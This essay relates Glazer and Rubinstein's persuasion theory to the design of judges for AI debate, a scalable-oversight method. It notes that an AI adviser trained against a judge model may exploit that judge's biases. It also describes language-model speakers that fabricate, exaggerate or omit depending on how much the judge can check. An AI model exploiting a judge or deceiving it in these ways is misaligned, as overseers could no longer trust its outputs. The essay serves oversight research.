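# Glazer and Rubinstein's persuasion theory and the design of judges for AI debate

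## Background: judging arguments that can be checked only in part

The economists Jacob Glazer and Ariel Rubinstein set out their version of persuasion theory in three papers between 2001 and 2006. It is about a decision-maker who knows little and has to listen to people who know more and want a particular decision. The decision-maker can check only some of what they say. Glazer and Rubinstein asked which rule for accepting and rejecting arguments leads to the fewest wrong decisions. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a way of training AI systems that puts a human in much the same position. Two AI systems argue about a question that the human could not answer alone, and the human picks the winner.

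Glazer and Rubinstein (2004), in *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion*, give the example of a job applicant who describes two similar past jobs. The employer wants to hire the applicant only if average performance across the two jobs was above some minimum, but has time to interview only one of the two former employers thoroughly. The applicant knows how both jobs went and wants the position regardless.

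Suppose an applicant's two past jobs are each scored from 0 to 1, every pair of scores is equally likely, and the employer should hire when the scores add up to at least 1. An employer who takes applicants at their word will hire everyone, since everyone will claim a good record, and will be wrong half the time. An employer who ignores what applicants say, calls the first former employer and hires if that score is at least 1/2 will be wrong a quarter of the time. Half of those errors are hiring applicants whose second score is too low, and the other half are rejecting applicants whose second score is high enough to make up for a weak first. Glazer and Rubinstein found a rule that reduces the error rate to one sixth by using what the applicant says to decide which former employer to call.

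### What the persuasion models share

In all three papers, the speakers know the state of the world, and the judge, who decides after hearing their arguments, does not. (Glazer and Rubinstein call the judge the "listener".) The judge knows only the prior, which is the probability of each state. In most of the examples, the state consists of aspects, single facts that someone can show or check separately, such as the worker's record in one past job. A speaker wants the same outcome whatever the state is. Two speakers who want opposite outcomes are debaters.

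Hard evidence is a statement that a speaker can make only if it is true, so making it proves that it is true. Cheap talk is a statement that anyone can make freely, whether or not it is true. The worker's account of the two jobs is cheap talk. The interview with a former employer yields hard evidence, because Glazer and Rubinstein assume that it reveals the truth about that job.

Glazer and Rubinstein (2006), in *A study in the pragmatics of persuasion*, model hard evidence formally. In each state x, the speaker can make only the statements in a set σ(x), so making statement s proves that the true state is one where s is available. A speaker may be able to prove a claim when it is true but not disprove it when it is false. For example, a traveller who has been to Paris can produce the train ticket, but one who has never been there may have no evidence of that.

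Hard evidence can still mislead, because the speaker selects it. Glazer and Rubinstein imagine a person who knows how all ten voters in an election will vote and mentions three who support candidate A. In a friendly conversation, this suggests that A is ahead, since a helpful friend would pick voters who represent the majority. If the person instead wants to convince the listener that A will win, the same three facts are weak evidence, because the person would have looked for three supporters however the other seven planned to vote. A sensible judge therefore draws conclusions from the speaker's choice of evidence as well as from its content.

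None of this would matter much if a judge could hear unlimited evidence. Suppose the right decision is the one favoured by a majority of five aspects. The judge could then ask one debater to prove that three aspects favour their side, rule for that debater if they succeed and against them if they fail, and never err. But evidence takes time to produce and attention to absorb, and Glazer and Rubinstein's *A Game Theoretic Approach to the Pragmatics of Debate* treats such limits as one of the things that shape the rules of debate.

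Within those limits the judge adopts a persuasion rule: a rule, announced in advance, for turning statements and evidence into a decision. Speakers know the rule and choose their words and evidence to suit it. Write A for the set of states in which the judge ought to accept the speaker's request, R for the remaining states, p(x) for the prior probability of state x, and α(x) for the highest chance of acceptance that a speaker in state x can obtain under the rule. Then

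mistake probability = Σ p(x) μ(x), summed over all states x,

where μ(x) = 1 − α(x) if x is in A, and μ(x) = α(x) if x is in R.

The judge can err by rejecting deserving speakers in states in A or by accepting undeserving ones in states in R. The best rule minimizes the total error. The speaker's welfare is not counted, and the analysis still holds if some errors are worse for the judge than others. The same idea applies to two debaters, except that μ(x) is then the chance of the wrong outcome when both play their best against each other.

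This calculation assumes commitment, meaning that the judge can keep to the announced rule after hearing the arguments. An employer who has promised to hire anyone with one reference above a certain bar may suspect from the applicant's choice of referee that the other job went badly, and want to break the promise. A rule is credible if the judge would still want to follow it after hearing the arguments, given some best response by the speaker. In the 2004 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein do not regard credibility as essential, since a judge might keep to a rule for outside reasons such as reputation. Their expository note removes the judge as a player. A fictitious designer picks the rule, and the judge follows it by instinct, as a listener follows the conventions of conversation.

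The three papers differ in who speaks and who chooses the evidence:

- Glazer and Rubinstein (2001), in *Debates and Decisions*, have two debaters, each of whom decides which favourable aspects to reveal.
- In the 2004 paper a single speaker talks freely, and the judge then chooses which one aspect to check, at random if the judge likes.
- The 2006 paper also has a single speaker, but here the speaker chooses which hard evidence to show and the judge can only react to it.

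### The 2018 debate game

In another example from the 2004 paper, a consultant advises a client on a project and wants it to go ahead whatever the facts are, but the client can verify only a few of the consultant's claims. If the consultant is an AI system that knows far more than the client, the situation is close to what AI researchers call scalable oversight, which *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) defines as the problem of supervising AI systems that are more intelligent than humans. Much recent progress in AI has come from training on tasks that a program can score, such as numerical problems, formal proofs and code with automated tests. The full output of an autonomous agent can't be scored this way, and even an expert may struggle to judge it. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) lists debate among the primary approaches to scalable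 oversight.

The basic game of Irving and colleagues has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the question, the answers and the statements, and decides which debater won.
5. The reward is zero-sum, so that one debater's gain is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

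The judge works from an instruction in ordinary language, for instance that the winner is whoever said the most useful true thing.

Irving and colleagues illustrate the game with the question of where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice says the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge might have chosen Bali after Bob's first answer and Alaska after Alice's objection, each time without knowing what came next. The debate should therefore stop only when one side has nothing left that could change the judge's mind.

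The debaters also follow one line of argument to its end instead of surveying beaches, prices and weather. A debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice had answered the case for Bali by switching to Hawaii, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to Alaska. The possible points and counterpoints form a tree far too large for a human to read, but Irving and colleagues argue that a single path through it is evidence about the whole tree if strong opponents chose every step. Similarly, an amateur can judge which of two professionals plays better Go by watching one game between them. A result from complexity theory is that, in an idealised version with perfect play, this lets a weak judge settle very hard questions.

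Irving and colleagues' case for AI debate depends on what they call the central claim, that it is harder for a debater to get away with a lie than for its opponent to expose one. If the claim holds, they hope that both debaters do best by telling the truth as convincingly as they can, that ordinary training methods can find this strategy, and that the resulting systems are about as capable as ones trained without any safety measures. They say that whether the claim holds in a particular setting is an empirical question, and they give reasons it might fail. People tend to judge arguments by whether they already believe the conclusion, so a debater who opens with a popular falsehood may be very hard to beat. A debater much stronger than its opponent may also tell lies that the opponent cannot refute.

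They address unequal strength by training through self-play, in which a model debates a copy of itself and the verdict determines the reward. Programs learned to play Go at a superhuman level in roughly this way. Judging every debate would take too much human time, so a second model can learn to predict human verdicts and judge most debates. After training, the system can give its answer and stop at step 2, without a debate. Answers with flaws that the opponent could expose lost reward during training, so the model should have learned to avoid such answers.

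### How the two models correspond

Later work on AI debate came close to Glazer and Rubinstein's models without citing them. *AI safety via debate* cites neither economist. Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, study "feature debate", in which the judge can verify any one feature of the world per debate, nearly the same restriction as in the 2004 paper. Their survey of earlier work covers argumentation in logic, computer science and law, and the only work by Rubinstein they cite is a game theory textbook he wrote with Martin Osborne.

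The model in Heckett and Conitzer's *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (2025) is closer still. Two informed agents make verifiable arguments to a judge, who commits in advance to a rule for picking the winner that is meant to keep the judge's error low. Heckett and Conitzer present this as a contribution to AI safety via debate. They cite Irving and colleagues, as well as a 1986 paper by Jerry Green and Jean-Jacques Laffont on partly verifiable information that Glazer and Rubinstein discussed in 2004, but none of their 17 references is to a paper by Glazer and Rubinstein. None of these works compares the persuasion models with the 2018 game, although someone may have done so outside the three reference lists checked. The correspondence in the following table is therefore an inference from the definitions of the models and the game.

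| Part | Persuasion models | 2018 debate game |
|---|---|---|
| What the judge does not know | The state of the world | The right answer, and any material too long to read |
| Informed parties | One speaker or two debaters | Two AI debaters |
| What they want | A fixed outcome, whatever the state | A verdict in their own favour |
| Limit on evidence | One aspect to check, or a few to show | A cap on the number and length of statements |
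| Hard evidence | An aspect that someone shows or checks | A revealed piece of the source material |
| Cheap talk | The speaker's unchecked account | Statements that the judge cannot check |
| Persuasion rule | A function from statements and evidence to decisions | The instruction to the judge, as the judge applies it |
| Standard of success | Lowest mistake probability | True and useful answers under best play |

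Debate matches persuasion theory most closely when debaters present hard evidence. When a question comes with material too large for the judge, such as an enormous image or the whole internet, the debaters may reveal small parts of it, and Irving and colleagues insist that these parts "cannot be a lie". They note that two debaters cannot usefully argue over whether a coin landed heads if nobody ever shows the coin. Most statements in a natural-language debate have no such guarantee. They start out as cheap talk, and only the opponent's chance to attack them constrains what a debater says.

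The two settings match less closely in what the parties want. Glazer and Rubinstein's debaters have fixed sides from the start, whereas an AI debater chooses the answer it will defend, and two AI debaters may both choose the true one. Kovařík and Carey get around this by splitting the game into an answering phase and an argumentation phase. Once the debaters have given different answers, each wants its own to win whether or not it is true, and the persuasion models apply from then on.

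Calculating a mistake probability also requires a prior, and the 2018 game has none. Kovařík and Carey add one, and a measure of how far the winning answer is from the truth. By default they look at the worst case, whereas Glazer and Rubinstein take the average. Kovařík and Carey's judge updates correctly on each revealed feature but ignores that a debater selected it. In the election example, that judge would treat three hand-picked supporters of A as a random sample.

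The two designs differ most in the persuasion rule. Glazer and Rubinstein's designer can choose any function from evidence to decisions and knows exactly what it is. In AI debate, the designer writes an instruction, but the effective rule is how the judge, with its habits and biases, applies that instruction. No one tells the debaters this rule, so they learn it from the verdicts during training and may end up knowing it better than the designer does.

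## One speaker and a judge who can check little

With a single speaker, nobody else can point out what the speaker leaves out, so the judge has only the persuasion rule to rely on. In the 2004 paper's job applicant example, Glazer and Rubinstein cut the probability of a mistake to one sixth with a simple rule. The applicant names one of two past jobs. The employer calls that former employer and hires the applicant if the score there is at least 2/3.

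### When the judge chooses what to check

This rule still makes mistakes about three groups of applicants. It rejects people with two middling scores, such as 0.6 and 0.6, who deserve the job but have no score above 2/3. It accepts people with an excellent first job and a terrible second one, and people with the reverse. Each group makes up 1/18 of all applicants, so the rule is wrong about 1/6 of them. It does better than always calling the same former employer because applicants have an interest in steering the call to their stronger job.

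No cleverer rule can do better, and the proof rests on what Glazer and Rubinstein call the L-principle. Take one applicant who deserves the job, with scores (i, j), and two who don't: one with the same first score, (i, s), and one with the same second score, (t, j). On a grid of scores the three form an L. Under any rule at all, their mistake probabilities satisfy

μ(i, j) + μ(i, s) + μ(t, j) ≥ 1.

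This is because the two undeserving applicants can copy whatever the deserving one says. If the employer hears those words and rejects, that is a mistake about the deserving applicant. If the employer accepts after checking the first job, the applicant who shares that first score could have said the same thing and been accepted. Accepting after checking the second job lets in the applicant who shares the second score, and accepting without any check lets in both. So however the employer's coin falls, at least one of the three could be judged wrongly, and the three probabilities of a mistake must add up to at least 1.

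For any applicant in the middling group, lowering either score by 1/3 while keeping the other fixed gives an undeserving applicant. These two undeserving applicants and the original form an L. The Ls built this way never overlap, and there are enough of them to force mistakes with probability at least 1/18. The same construction works for each of the other two groups, in separate parts of the square of possible scores, so every rule errs with probability at least 3/18.

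For two aspects and finitely many states, Glazer and Rubinstein show that the judge can find an optimal rule by minimising the total mistake probability subject to the L-principle's inequalities. This is a linear programming problem, and some rule always achieves its solution using at most one toss of a fair coin. The speaker reports both aspects, and the judge either rejects, checks a particular aspect, or tosses the coin to choose between two such responses. If a share δ of speakers deserve acceptance, rejecting everyone errs with probability δ, and checking one aspect of the speaker's report at random errs with probability at most (1 − δ)/2. The smaller of these is never above 1/3, so the optimal rule's mistake probability isn't either.

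The coin doesn't help the employer in the job example, but it does help when the speaker has three aspects, each good or bad with equal probability, and deserves acceptance if at least two are good. Suppose the speaker must name two good aspects and the judge checks one of them at random. Speakers with two or three good aspects always pass. A speaker with only one must also name a bad one, and passes half the time. Three of the eight states have exactly one good aspect, so the mistake probability is 3 × 1/2 × 1/8 = 3/16. The L-principle shows that no rule can do better. A deterministic rule is either right or wrong about each state, so its mistake probability is a multiple of 1/8. The lowest it can reach is 2/8, for example by accepting anyone who can show that aspect 1 or aspect 2 is good.

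The advantage can be larger. Suppose a lawyer argues that two witnesses contradict each other, and the court has time to investigate only one of them. One testimony alone doesn't show whether the two conflict. If each testimony can take ten equally likely values, the best deterministic rule errs in 9 of the 100 states. Asking the lawyer for both testimonies and checking one at random reduces the error to the equivalent of 5 states, because a lawyer whose witnesses agree has to misreport one testimony, and the court catches the lie half the time.

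Glazer and Rubinstein also give conditions under which the judge doesn't need randomness. Each state has two aspects, both measured from 0 to 1, and all combinations are equally likely. A higher value of either aspect never counts against the speaker. The undeserving states form a convex set, so any average of two undeserving states is also undeserving. Under these conditions, a threshold for each aspect is optimal, as in the job example. Without convexity, the judge may need randomness. In one such example, on a five-by-five grid where higher is always better, the best rule makes the equivalent of 4.5 mistakes, a number that no deterministic rule can produce.

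### When the speaker chooses the evidence

In the 2006 paper, the judge can only accept or reject what the speaker shows, but may choose between the two at random. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that when the number of states is finite, some deterministic rule is always optimal. The proof starts with the statements that persuade with the lowest probability strictly between 0 and 1, and the speakers who rely on them. Glazer and Rubinstein raise this probability to the next level if deserving speakers are at least as common in this group as undeserving ones, and cut it to zero if not. Neither change increases the total error, and repeating the step removes every intermediate probability.

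Finding the right deterministic rule can still take thought. Suppose there are five aspects, each equally likely to be favourable or unfavourable, and the speaker deserves acceptance if at least three are favourable. The speaker can show only two. If the judge accepts whenever the speaker shows two favourable aspects, the judge wrongly accepts in all ten states where exactly two are favourable, so the probability of a mistake is 10/32.

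The judge does better by restricting which two aspects the speaker can show. Suppose only neighbouring pairs count (1 and 2, 2 and 3, 3 and 4, or 4 and 5). The judge then wrongly accepts in four states and wrongly rejects in one, where aspects 1, 3 and 5 are the favourable ones and no two of them are neighbours. The mistake probability is therefore 5/32. The judge does better still by dividing the aspects into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5} and demanding two favourable aspects from the same group. Any three aspects must include two from one group, so every deserving speaker can comply. An undeserving speaker can comply in only four states, so the mistake probability falls to 4/32.

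The L-principle again shows that this is optimal. For each of the ten states with exactly three favourable aspects, a deterministic rule must err either in that state or in one of the three states where two of those aspects, and no others, are favourable. One mistake can account for at most three of the ten cases, so three mistakes account for at most nine and are not enough. The grouping is arbitrary, since nothing in the aspects themselves makes 1 and 2 better evidence than 1 and 4. It works because it is announced in advance. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that it will seem natural when the groups are already familiar, as when the five aspects are the opinions of three women and two men.

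The two papers reach different conclusions about randomness because the judge can randomise different things. In the 2004 model, the judge can randomise which claim to check. A speaker who doesn't know which claim will be checked has a reason to be careful about all of them, so the judge learns more than the single check reveals. In the 2006 model, the judge can randomise only the verdict, which gives the speaker no reason to be careful. If the judge could choose what to check in the five-aspect example, randomising would help there too. Suppose the speaker must name three favourable aspects and the judge checks two of them at random. A speaker with only two favourable aspects then passes one time in three, and the mistake probability is 10/96, compared with 12/96 under the best deterministic rule.

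In *Persuasion and dynamic communication*, Sher (2014) puts both models into one framework. Under a static rule the judge reacts to evidence, while under a dynamic rule the judge lets the speaker make a claim first and then requests evidence for it. Sher proves that a dynamic rule can beat the best static one only if the judge's requests are unpredictable, because a speaker who can predict a request could answer it at the start. When there are three yes/no aspects and the speaker deserves acceptance if an even number of them are "yes", the best static rule errs 3/8 of the time and the best dynamic rule errs 1/3 of the time.

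Sher also gives a condition, "foresight", under which the judge doesn't need to randomize. It holds if every deserving speaker has a piece of evidence that is hardest to fake, meaning that any undeserving speaker who could produce it could also produce everything else the deserving speaker has. The judge can then ask for that piece of evidence. The same paper identifies a limit of the L-principle. When the judge can see a fixed number of aspects, the principle is guaranteed to capture all the constraints on dynamic rules only if that number is one less than the total.

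### Whether the judge has to keep a promise

So far the judge has stuck to the announced rule. Glazer and Rubinstein test how much this matters using the example of a television producer who wants a guest with strong views, hawkish or dovish. The candidate is a hawk with probability 0.2, a dove with probability 0.2, a pretender who can talk like either with probability 0.3, and an ignoramus who can only stay silent with probability 0.3.

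A producer who reasons naively will reject a speaker who sounds dovish, because the speaker is more likely to be a pretender (0.3) than a dove (0.2). The same goes for hawkish talk. Nobody gets on the programme, and the producer is wrong 40% of the time. Inviting anyone who expresses a view is better, because the producer is then wrong only about the pretenders, who make up 30% of cases.

Whether the producer still wants to follow that rule after the interview depends on what pretenders do. If they all talk like doves, a dovish candidate is more likely to be a pretender than a real dove, and the producer will want to back out. If pretenders choose either role with equal probability, a dovish candidate is a real dove with probability 0.2/0.35, or 4/7, and the producer will want to follow the rule. Glazer and Rubinstein call equal mixing a knife-edge condition, but with their numbers the split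 need not be exactly equal. If pretenders play the dove with probability q, the producer will accept dovish candidates as long as 0.3q is at most 0.2, and hawkish ones as long as 0.3(1 − q) is at most 0.2, so any q from 1/3 to 2/3 works. Pretenders have no reason to prefer a q inside this range to one outside it, since both roles lead to an invitation.

For finite problems with a yes-or-no decision, Glazer and Rubinstein prove that a suitable mixture always exists, so every optimal rule is credible. They also find a credible optimal rule in the 2004 model, with undeserving speakers randomising over which deserving speaker to imitate. Sher extends this to dynamic rules in general. The job example needs no randomising. If applicants always show their better score, an employer who sees a score of t knows that the other lies between 0 and t. The chance that the two add up to at least 1 is then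 above one half exactly when t is above 2/3.

In 2006 Glazer and Rubinstein knew of no general principle that explained the result. Hancart's *The (No) Value of Commitment* (2025) gives one, building on work by Ben-Porath and colleagues. The judge gains nothing from commitment if, under the optimal rule, the judge does equally well whichever best response the speaker picks. A yes-or-no decision meets this condition because all of a speaker's best responses lead to the same chance of acceptance, and the judge's error depends only on that chance.

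The result can fail when there are three possible decisions. The 2006 paper gives an abstract counterexample whose numbers fit a grant application. The applicant deserves a full grant with probability 0.4 and a half grant with probability 0.6. The judge can pay in full, pay half or refuse, and gets 1 for the right payment, −1 for the wrong one and 0 for refusing. Applicants want as much money as possible. Those who deserve half can prove it or keep quiet, while those who deserve the full amount have no proof.

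The best rule is to pay half a grant to anyone who offers proof and refuse everyone else. Applicants who deserve half will then prove it, and the judge gets 0.6 on average. But the judge now knows that anyone without proof deserves a full grant, so refusing them looks perverse. If the judge pays them after all, the applicants who deserve half will withhold their proof too. A judge who can't commit to a rule can get only 0.2, for instance by paying half to everyone.

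Sher (2011), in *Credibility and determinism in a game of persuasion*, shows that however many decisions there are, neither commitment nor randomness helps the judge if the judge's utility is a concave transformation of the speaker's. Roughly, as the outcome gets better for the speaker, the judge's utility may rise and then fall, but it may not fall and then rise. This condition always holds with two decisions. The grant example violates it because, for an applicant who deserves the full amount, the judge's utility goes from 0 to −1 to 1 as the payment increases.

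The speaker's motives also matter. *Communicating with Anecdotes* (2022) studies a speaker who wants both to inform and to persuade the judge, and finds that even a small wish to persuade can do significant damage if the judge can't commit.

### A laboratory test

Burdea, Montero and Sefton (2023), in *Communication with Partially Verifiable Information*, tested both models on 540 students at the University of Nottingham. Each speaker saw two cards with values from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. The judge then accepted or rejected the hand, and earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. A hand was good if the cards added up to at least 11 in some sessions, or at least 9 in others. In one version the judge saw neither card, in another the judge picked a card to look at, and in a third the speaker picked the card. Pairs changed over 30 rounds, and judges could not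 commit to a rule.

| Share of correct decisions | Good hand is 11 or more | Good hand is 9 or more |
|---|---|---|
| No evidence | 0.52 | 0.64 |
| Judge picks the card | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Speaker picks the card | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| Best possible in equilibrium, with evidence | 0.81 | 0.89 |

Seeing one card helped a great deal, and who picked it made no significant difference. The theory predicts this for these games if players settle on the best equilibrium for the judge, though many worse ones exist. Players' behavior did depend on who picked the card. With the threshold at 11, speakers who had the choice showed their higher card 96% of the time. Judges who had the choice checked the higher claim only 65% of the time and seemed more intent on catching lies. They nearly always rejected speakers they caught lying and were rather lenient with the rest.

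Burdea and colleagues calculated how various rules would have done against the speakers' actual behaviour. One theoretically optimal rule is to check the higher claim and accept if it is true, is at least 7, and comes with a claim to a good hand. This rule would have been right 84.8% of the time, against 85.3% for the best response they could construct. Ignoring the claimed total and looking only for a 7 would have given 81.7%. Part of the difference comes from the nearly one-fifth of speakers with bad hands who admitted it. The experiment does not show how people handle problems in which random checks are essential, because a deterministic rule is already optimal here.

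### A single AI adviser before a judge

None of these economic papers deals with AI judges, so their consequences for an AI adviser are inferences. Suppose a developer trains the adviser to win approval from a judge model whose weights and instructions stay fixed. Fixing them commits the judge to treating the same transcript the same way, however the adviser's behaviour changes. It can't start to discount doves if too many others pretend to be doves.

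The judge is committed to a rule, but nobody chose that rule to minimise mistakes. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites earlier findings that language models acting as judges favour answers in certain positions, longer answers and their own output. A judge's bias towards long answers is then part of its persuasion rule, and an adviser trained against that judge has an incentive to exploit it.

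The results on randomness suggest that a developer should randomize which of the adviser's claims to look up, or which piece of code to run. This can help a lot, provided the adviser can't predict the choice. Randomizing the verdict, as a judge model does when it samples its answers, doesn't improve accuracy in the 2006 model.

Many AI judges also give more than a yes or no. The judge in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2025), for example, reports its confidence from 1 to 5 along with its verdict. If the adviser's reward depends on such a score, the binary theorem no longer applies, but Sher's condition may. The condition holds if the adviser wants the highest score and the judge's loss is the square of its scoring error. It may fail when a half measure is worse than either extreme. For example, approving half of a software migration could be worse than approving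 all or none of it, and the judge may then need a binding commitment to its rule.

The closest experiment with AI systems uses graded judgments of this kind. In *Verification Required*, Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein (2026) had five language models play speaker and judge in simulated recruitment, insurance claims and used-car sales. The speaker described several attributes, some of them checkable, and the judge used a limited budget for checks before estimating every attribute. Models that did well as speakers often did worse as judges. Speakers switched between fabrication, exaggeration and omission depending on how much the judge could check. Judges were harder to mislead when their prompt included a summary of strategies that had worked in earlier games.

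In these games, each claim reduces the speaker's payoff, and the speaker faces a penalty if a reliable check exposes a lie. In Glazer and Rubinstein's games, the judge can penalize the speaker only by refusing the request. The results are therefore better evidence of how language models respond to checking in general than of whether the theorems hold for them.

Credibility is the hardest part to carry over, because it depends on speakers playing the right mixture and training gives them no reason to do so. A pretender trained against a producer who accepts both roles may well settle on always playing the dove. This does no harm while the judge stays fixed. But if the developer retrains the judge on recent cases, it will learn to reject doves and accept hawks. The error rate first drops to 20%, because the judge is wrong only when it rejects real doves, and then rises to 50% when the pretenders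 switch to playing hawks. Retraining the judge again reverses the roles. A system that spends equal time in the two phases will be wrong 35% of the time, compared with 30% for a judge that never changed its rule.

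## Two debaters and the rule for choosing a winner

A second debater has a reason to point out whatever the first one leaves out. In their 2001 paper, Glazer and Rubinstein worked out how much this helps a judge who can still hear only two arguments.

Glazer and Rubinstein return to the five-aspect problem with its 32 equally likely states, but now each aspect favours either debater 1 or debater 2, and the debater favoured by more aspects should win. Debaters can show only aspects in their own favour, and they can't lie.

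The fewest mistakes a judge can make, counting a coin toss as half a mistake, depend on who speaks and when:

- 4 if one debater makes both arguments, under the grouping rule described earlier
- 5 if each debater makes one argument at the same time
- 3 if debater 1 makes an argument and debater 2 replies

When the debaters speak at the same time, one of the best rules places the aspects in a circle and lets debater 2 win only by showing a neighbour of the aspect that debater 1 shows. If three aspects in a row support debater 1, showing the middle one guarantees a win. But in ten states neither debater has a safe choice, so each has to guess what the other will show, and the debater who should lose wins half the time.

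### Why a good reply depends on the argument

If debater 2 speaks second, the judge can use a different list of winning replies for each opening argument. This rule makes only three mistakes:

| Debater 1 shows aspect | Replies that win for debater 2 | Replies that lose for debater 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2 | 3, 5 | 1, 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 1, 2, 5 |
| 4 | 2, 5 | 1, 3 |
| 5 | 1, 4 | 2, 3 |

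Suppose aspects 2, 3 and 5 favour debater 1, who therefore should win. Debater 1 can win by showing aspect 2, because the only winning replies are aspects 3 and 5, and debater 2 has neither. Opening with aspect 3 would be a mistake, because debater 2 could win by replying with aspect 4.

The rule goes wrong in three states:

- Only aspects 1 and 2 favour debater 1. Debater 1 shows aspect 1, debater 2 can't reply with 2, and debater 1 wins with a minority.
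- Only aspects 3 and 4 favour debater 1. Debater 1 shows aspect 3, debater 2 can't reply with 4, and debater 1 again wins with a minority.
- Aspects 1, 3 and 5 favour debater 1. Debater 2 can answer aspect 1 with 2, and either of the others with 4, so debater 1 loses despite having a majority.

No list of replies makes fewer than three mistakes. Each opening forms a set with all the replies that beat it, and debater 1 wins exactly when every aspect in one of these five sets is in their favour. An opening with no winning reply causes at least five mistakes. A set of two aspects causes one, in the state where only those two favour debater 1. Larger sets avoid that mistake but cover fewer of the ten states in which debater 1 should win with exactly three aspects. A set of two covers three of these states, and a set of three covers only one. With no sets of two, the rule covers at most five of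 the ten. With one, it covers at most seven, so it misses at least three and makes at least four mistakes in all. With two, it can cover nine, for a total of three mistakes. Three sets of two already cause three mistakes by themselves.

In the table, debater 1 wins if he shows aspect 1 and debater 2 replies with 3, and also if he shows aspect 3 and debater 2 replies with 1. This violates what Glazer and Rubinstein call the debate consistency principle: if x wins when y is the reply, then y should not win when x is the reply. They prove that every optimal rule violates it. A rule with only three mistakes has at most eight winning replies, but there are ten pairs of aspects, so some pairs have no winning reply in either direction.

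The violation makes sense because the judge can draw an inference from what debater 2 did not say. If debater 2 answers aspect 1 with aspect 3, debater 2 presumably could not show aspect 2, so aspects 1 and 2 both favor debater 1. Debater 1 has the majority in three of the four states that fit this exchange, so the judge is right to rule for debater 1.

The same reasoning applies to the rest of the table, so the rule is credible if the debaters play suitable strategies. But Glazer and Rubinstein describe another equilibrium, which they find particularly natural. Both debaters work through the aspects in numerical order, and the judge treats any aspect they skip as a concession. This equilibrium leads to seven mistakes. Even though the better rule is credible, announcing it in advance is useful because everyone might otherwise settle into the worse equilibrium.

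Glazer and Rubinstein tested whether students at Tel Aviv University also thought that a reply's strength depends on what it answers. In one question, an opponent has shown that education in Bangkok has got worse, and the student can show that it has improved in Mexico City, Manila, Cairo or Brussels. Half of 38 students chose Manila, and no other city got more than 21%. When the opponent's city was Amsterdam, 78% of 62 students chose Brussels. In another question, about which of two television channels is better, the opponent has quoted an expert's report on Tuesday's programmes, and the student can reply with a report on Wednesday's or Thursday's. About 69% of 58 students chose Wednesday, although neither day is more important than the other.

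The groups were small, and the students' answers show which replies seem persuasive, not whether judges decide better. The students' preference for nearby replies also isn't the optimal rule. If the aspects are arranged in a line and debater 2 must reply with a neighbouring aspect, the judge makes five mistakes.

Other rules that are easy to put into words do no better. Of the five cities in the Bangkok question, two are in the Far East. The best reply rule that uses only these two categories requires debater 2 to answer a Far Eastern city with the other Far Eastern city, and any other city with another from outside the Far East. The judge makes seven mistakes under this rule, but only four with a single speaker who must show two cities from the same category. Adding a debater can therefore make the judge less accurate if the rule for replies has to be simple.

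On the other hand, the judge need not make any mistakes if debaters may make claims without proving them. Suppose debater 1 names three aspects as favourable, and debater 2 wins by proving that one of them is not. Debater 1 can then win only if most of the aspects really are favourable, and nobody has to prove more than one fact. Irving and colleagues proposed a similar game, in which the debaters describe a picture of a cat or a dog that the judge can't see, and each may reveal a single pixel. If one debater lies about the colour of a pixel, the other can reveal it and win, so choosing not to reveal it in effect concedes the claim. When Irving and colleagues played the game informally, they found it extremely difficult to lie. Both games work only if the opponent can tell which claim is false.

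### A judge who takes evidence at face value

The 2018 paper also has an experiment with a judge that draws no conclusions from the debaters' choices. The experiment used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Two programs, one assigned to be honest and the other to lie, saw a whole image. Each named a digit, and they then took turns revealing one pixel at a time. The judge, a small neural network that saw only the revealed pixels, picked whichever of the two digits it rated more likely. Irving and colleagues had trained it on randomly chosen pixels and kept it fixed during the debates.

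This judge identified the right digit 59.4% of the time from six random pixels. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest debater won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The judge's task is easier in a debate because it chooses between only two digits, but the liar could pick whichever of the nine wrong digits worked best.

The honest debater's win rate with six pixels fell to 74.4% when the liar didn't have to name a digit in advance. Successful lies were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only pixels with ink in them, which stopped the honest debater from pointing to a blank spot where an 8 would have a line.

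Later experiments have mostly used text. According to *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, debate can beat a single adviser when the debaters quote from a passage that the judge can't see, but the gains are smaller in areas such as mathematics and coding. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviews earlier experiments and reports that debate significantly outperforms asking a weak AI judge directly only when the debaters have information that the judge lacks.

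Kovařík and Carey's feature debate grew out of the MNIST game. The world is a list of features, and the question has an answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. Each debater gives an answer and then reveals one feature per round. The judge then works out the expected answer from the revealed features, ignoring the fact that the debaters chose them, and rewards the debater whose answer is closer to it. Kovařík and Carey leave out lies because the judge can check any single feature, so lying about one would be a bad move.

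If the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough, because either debater can reveal them all alone. With N + 1 relevant features, the error can be large. Suppose each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the answer is 1 if an odd number of the N + 1 features are 1, and 0 otherwise. If even one feature is missing, the judge's estimate is one half. Since neither debater can reveal every feature alone, both do best to answer "one half", which is always wrong by 1/2. For some questions, the worst-case error is 1, the largest possible.

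Kovařík and Carey don't apply their judge to the five-aspect problem, but the result is easy to work out. With one argument each, both debaters can show an aspect in their favour in 30 of the 32 states. The judge ignores how they selected those aspects and treats the other three as random, so it considers either side equally likely to have the majority. Tossing a coin in those 30 states gives 15 mistakes on average. A judge who skipped the debate and always tossed a coin would average 16, while one who followed Glazer and Rubinstein's table would make 3. With two arguments a side, the judge who ignores selection would still average 10 mistakes. With three a side, it would make none.

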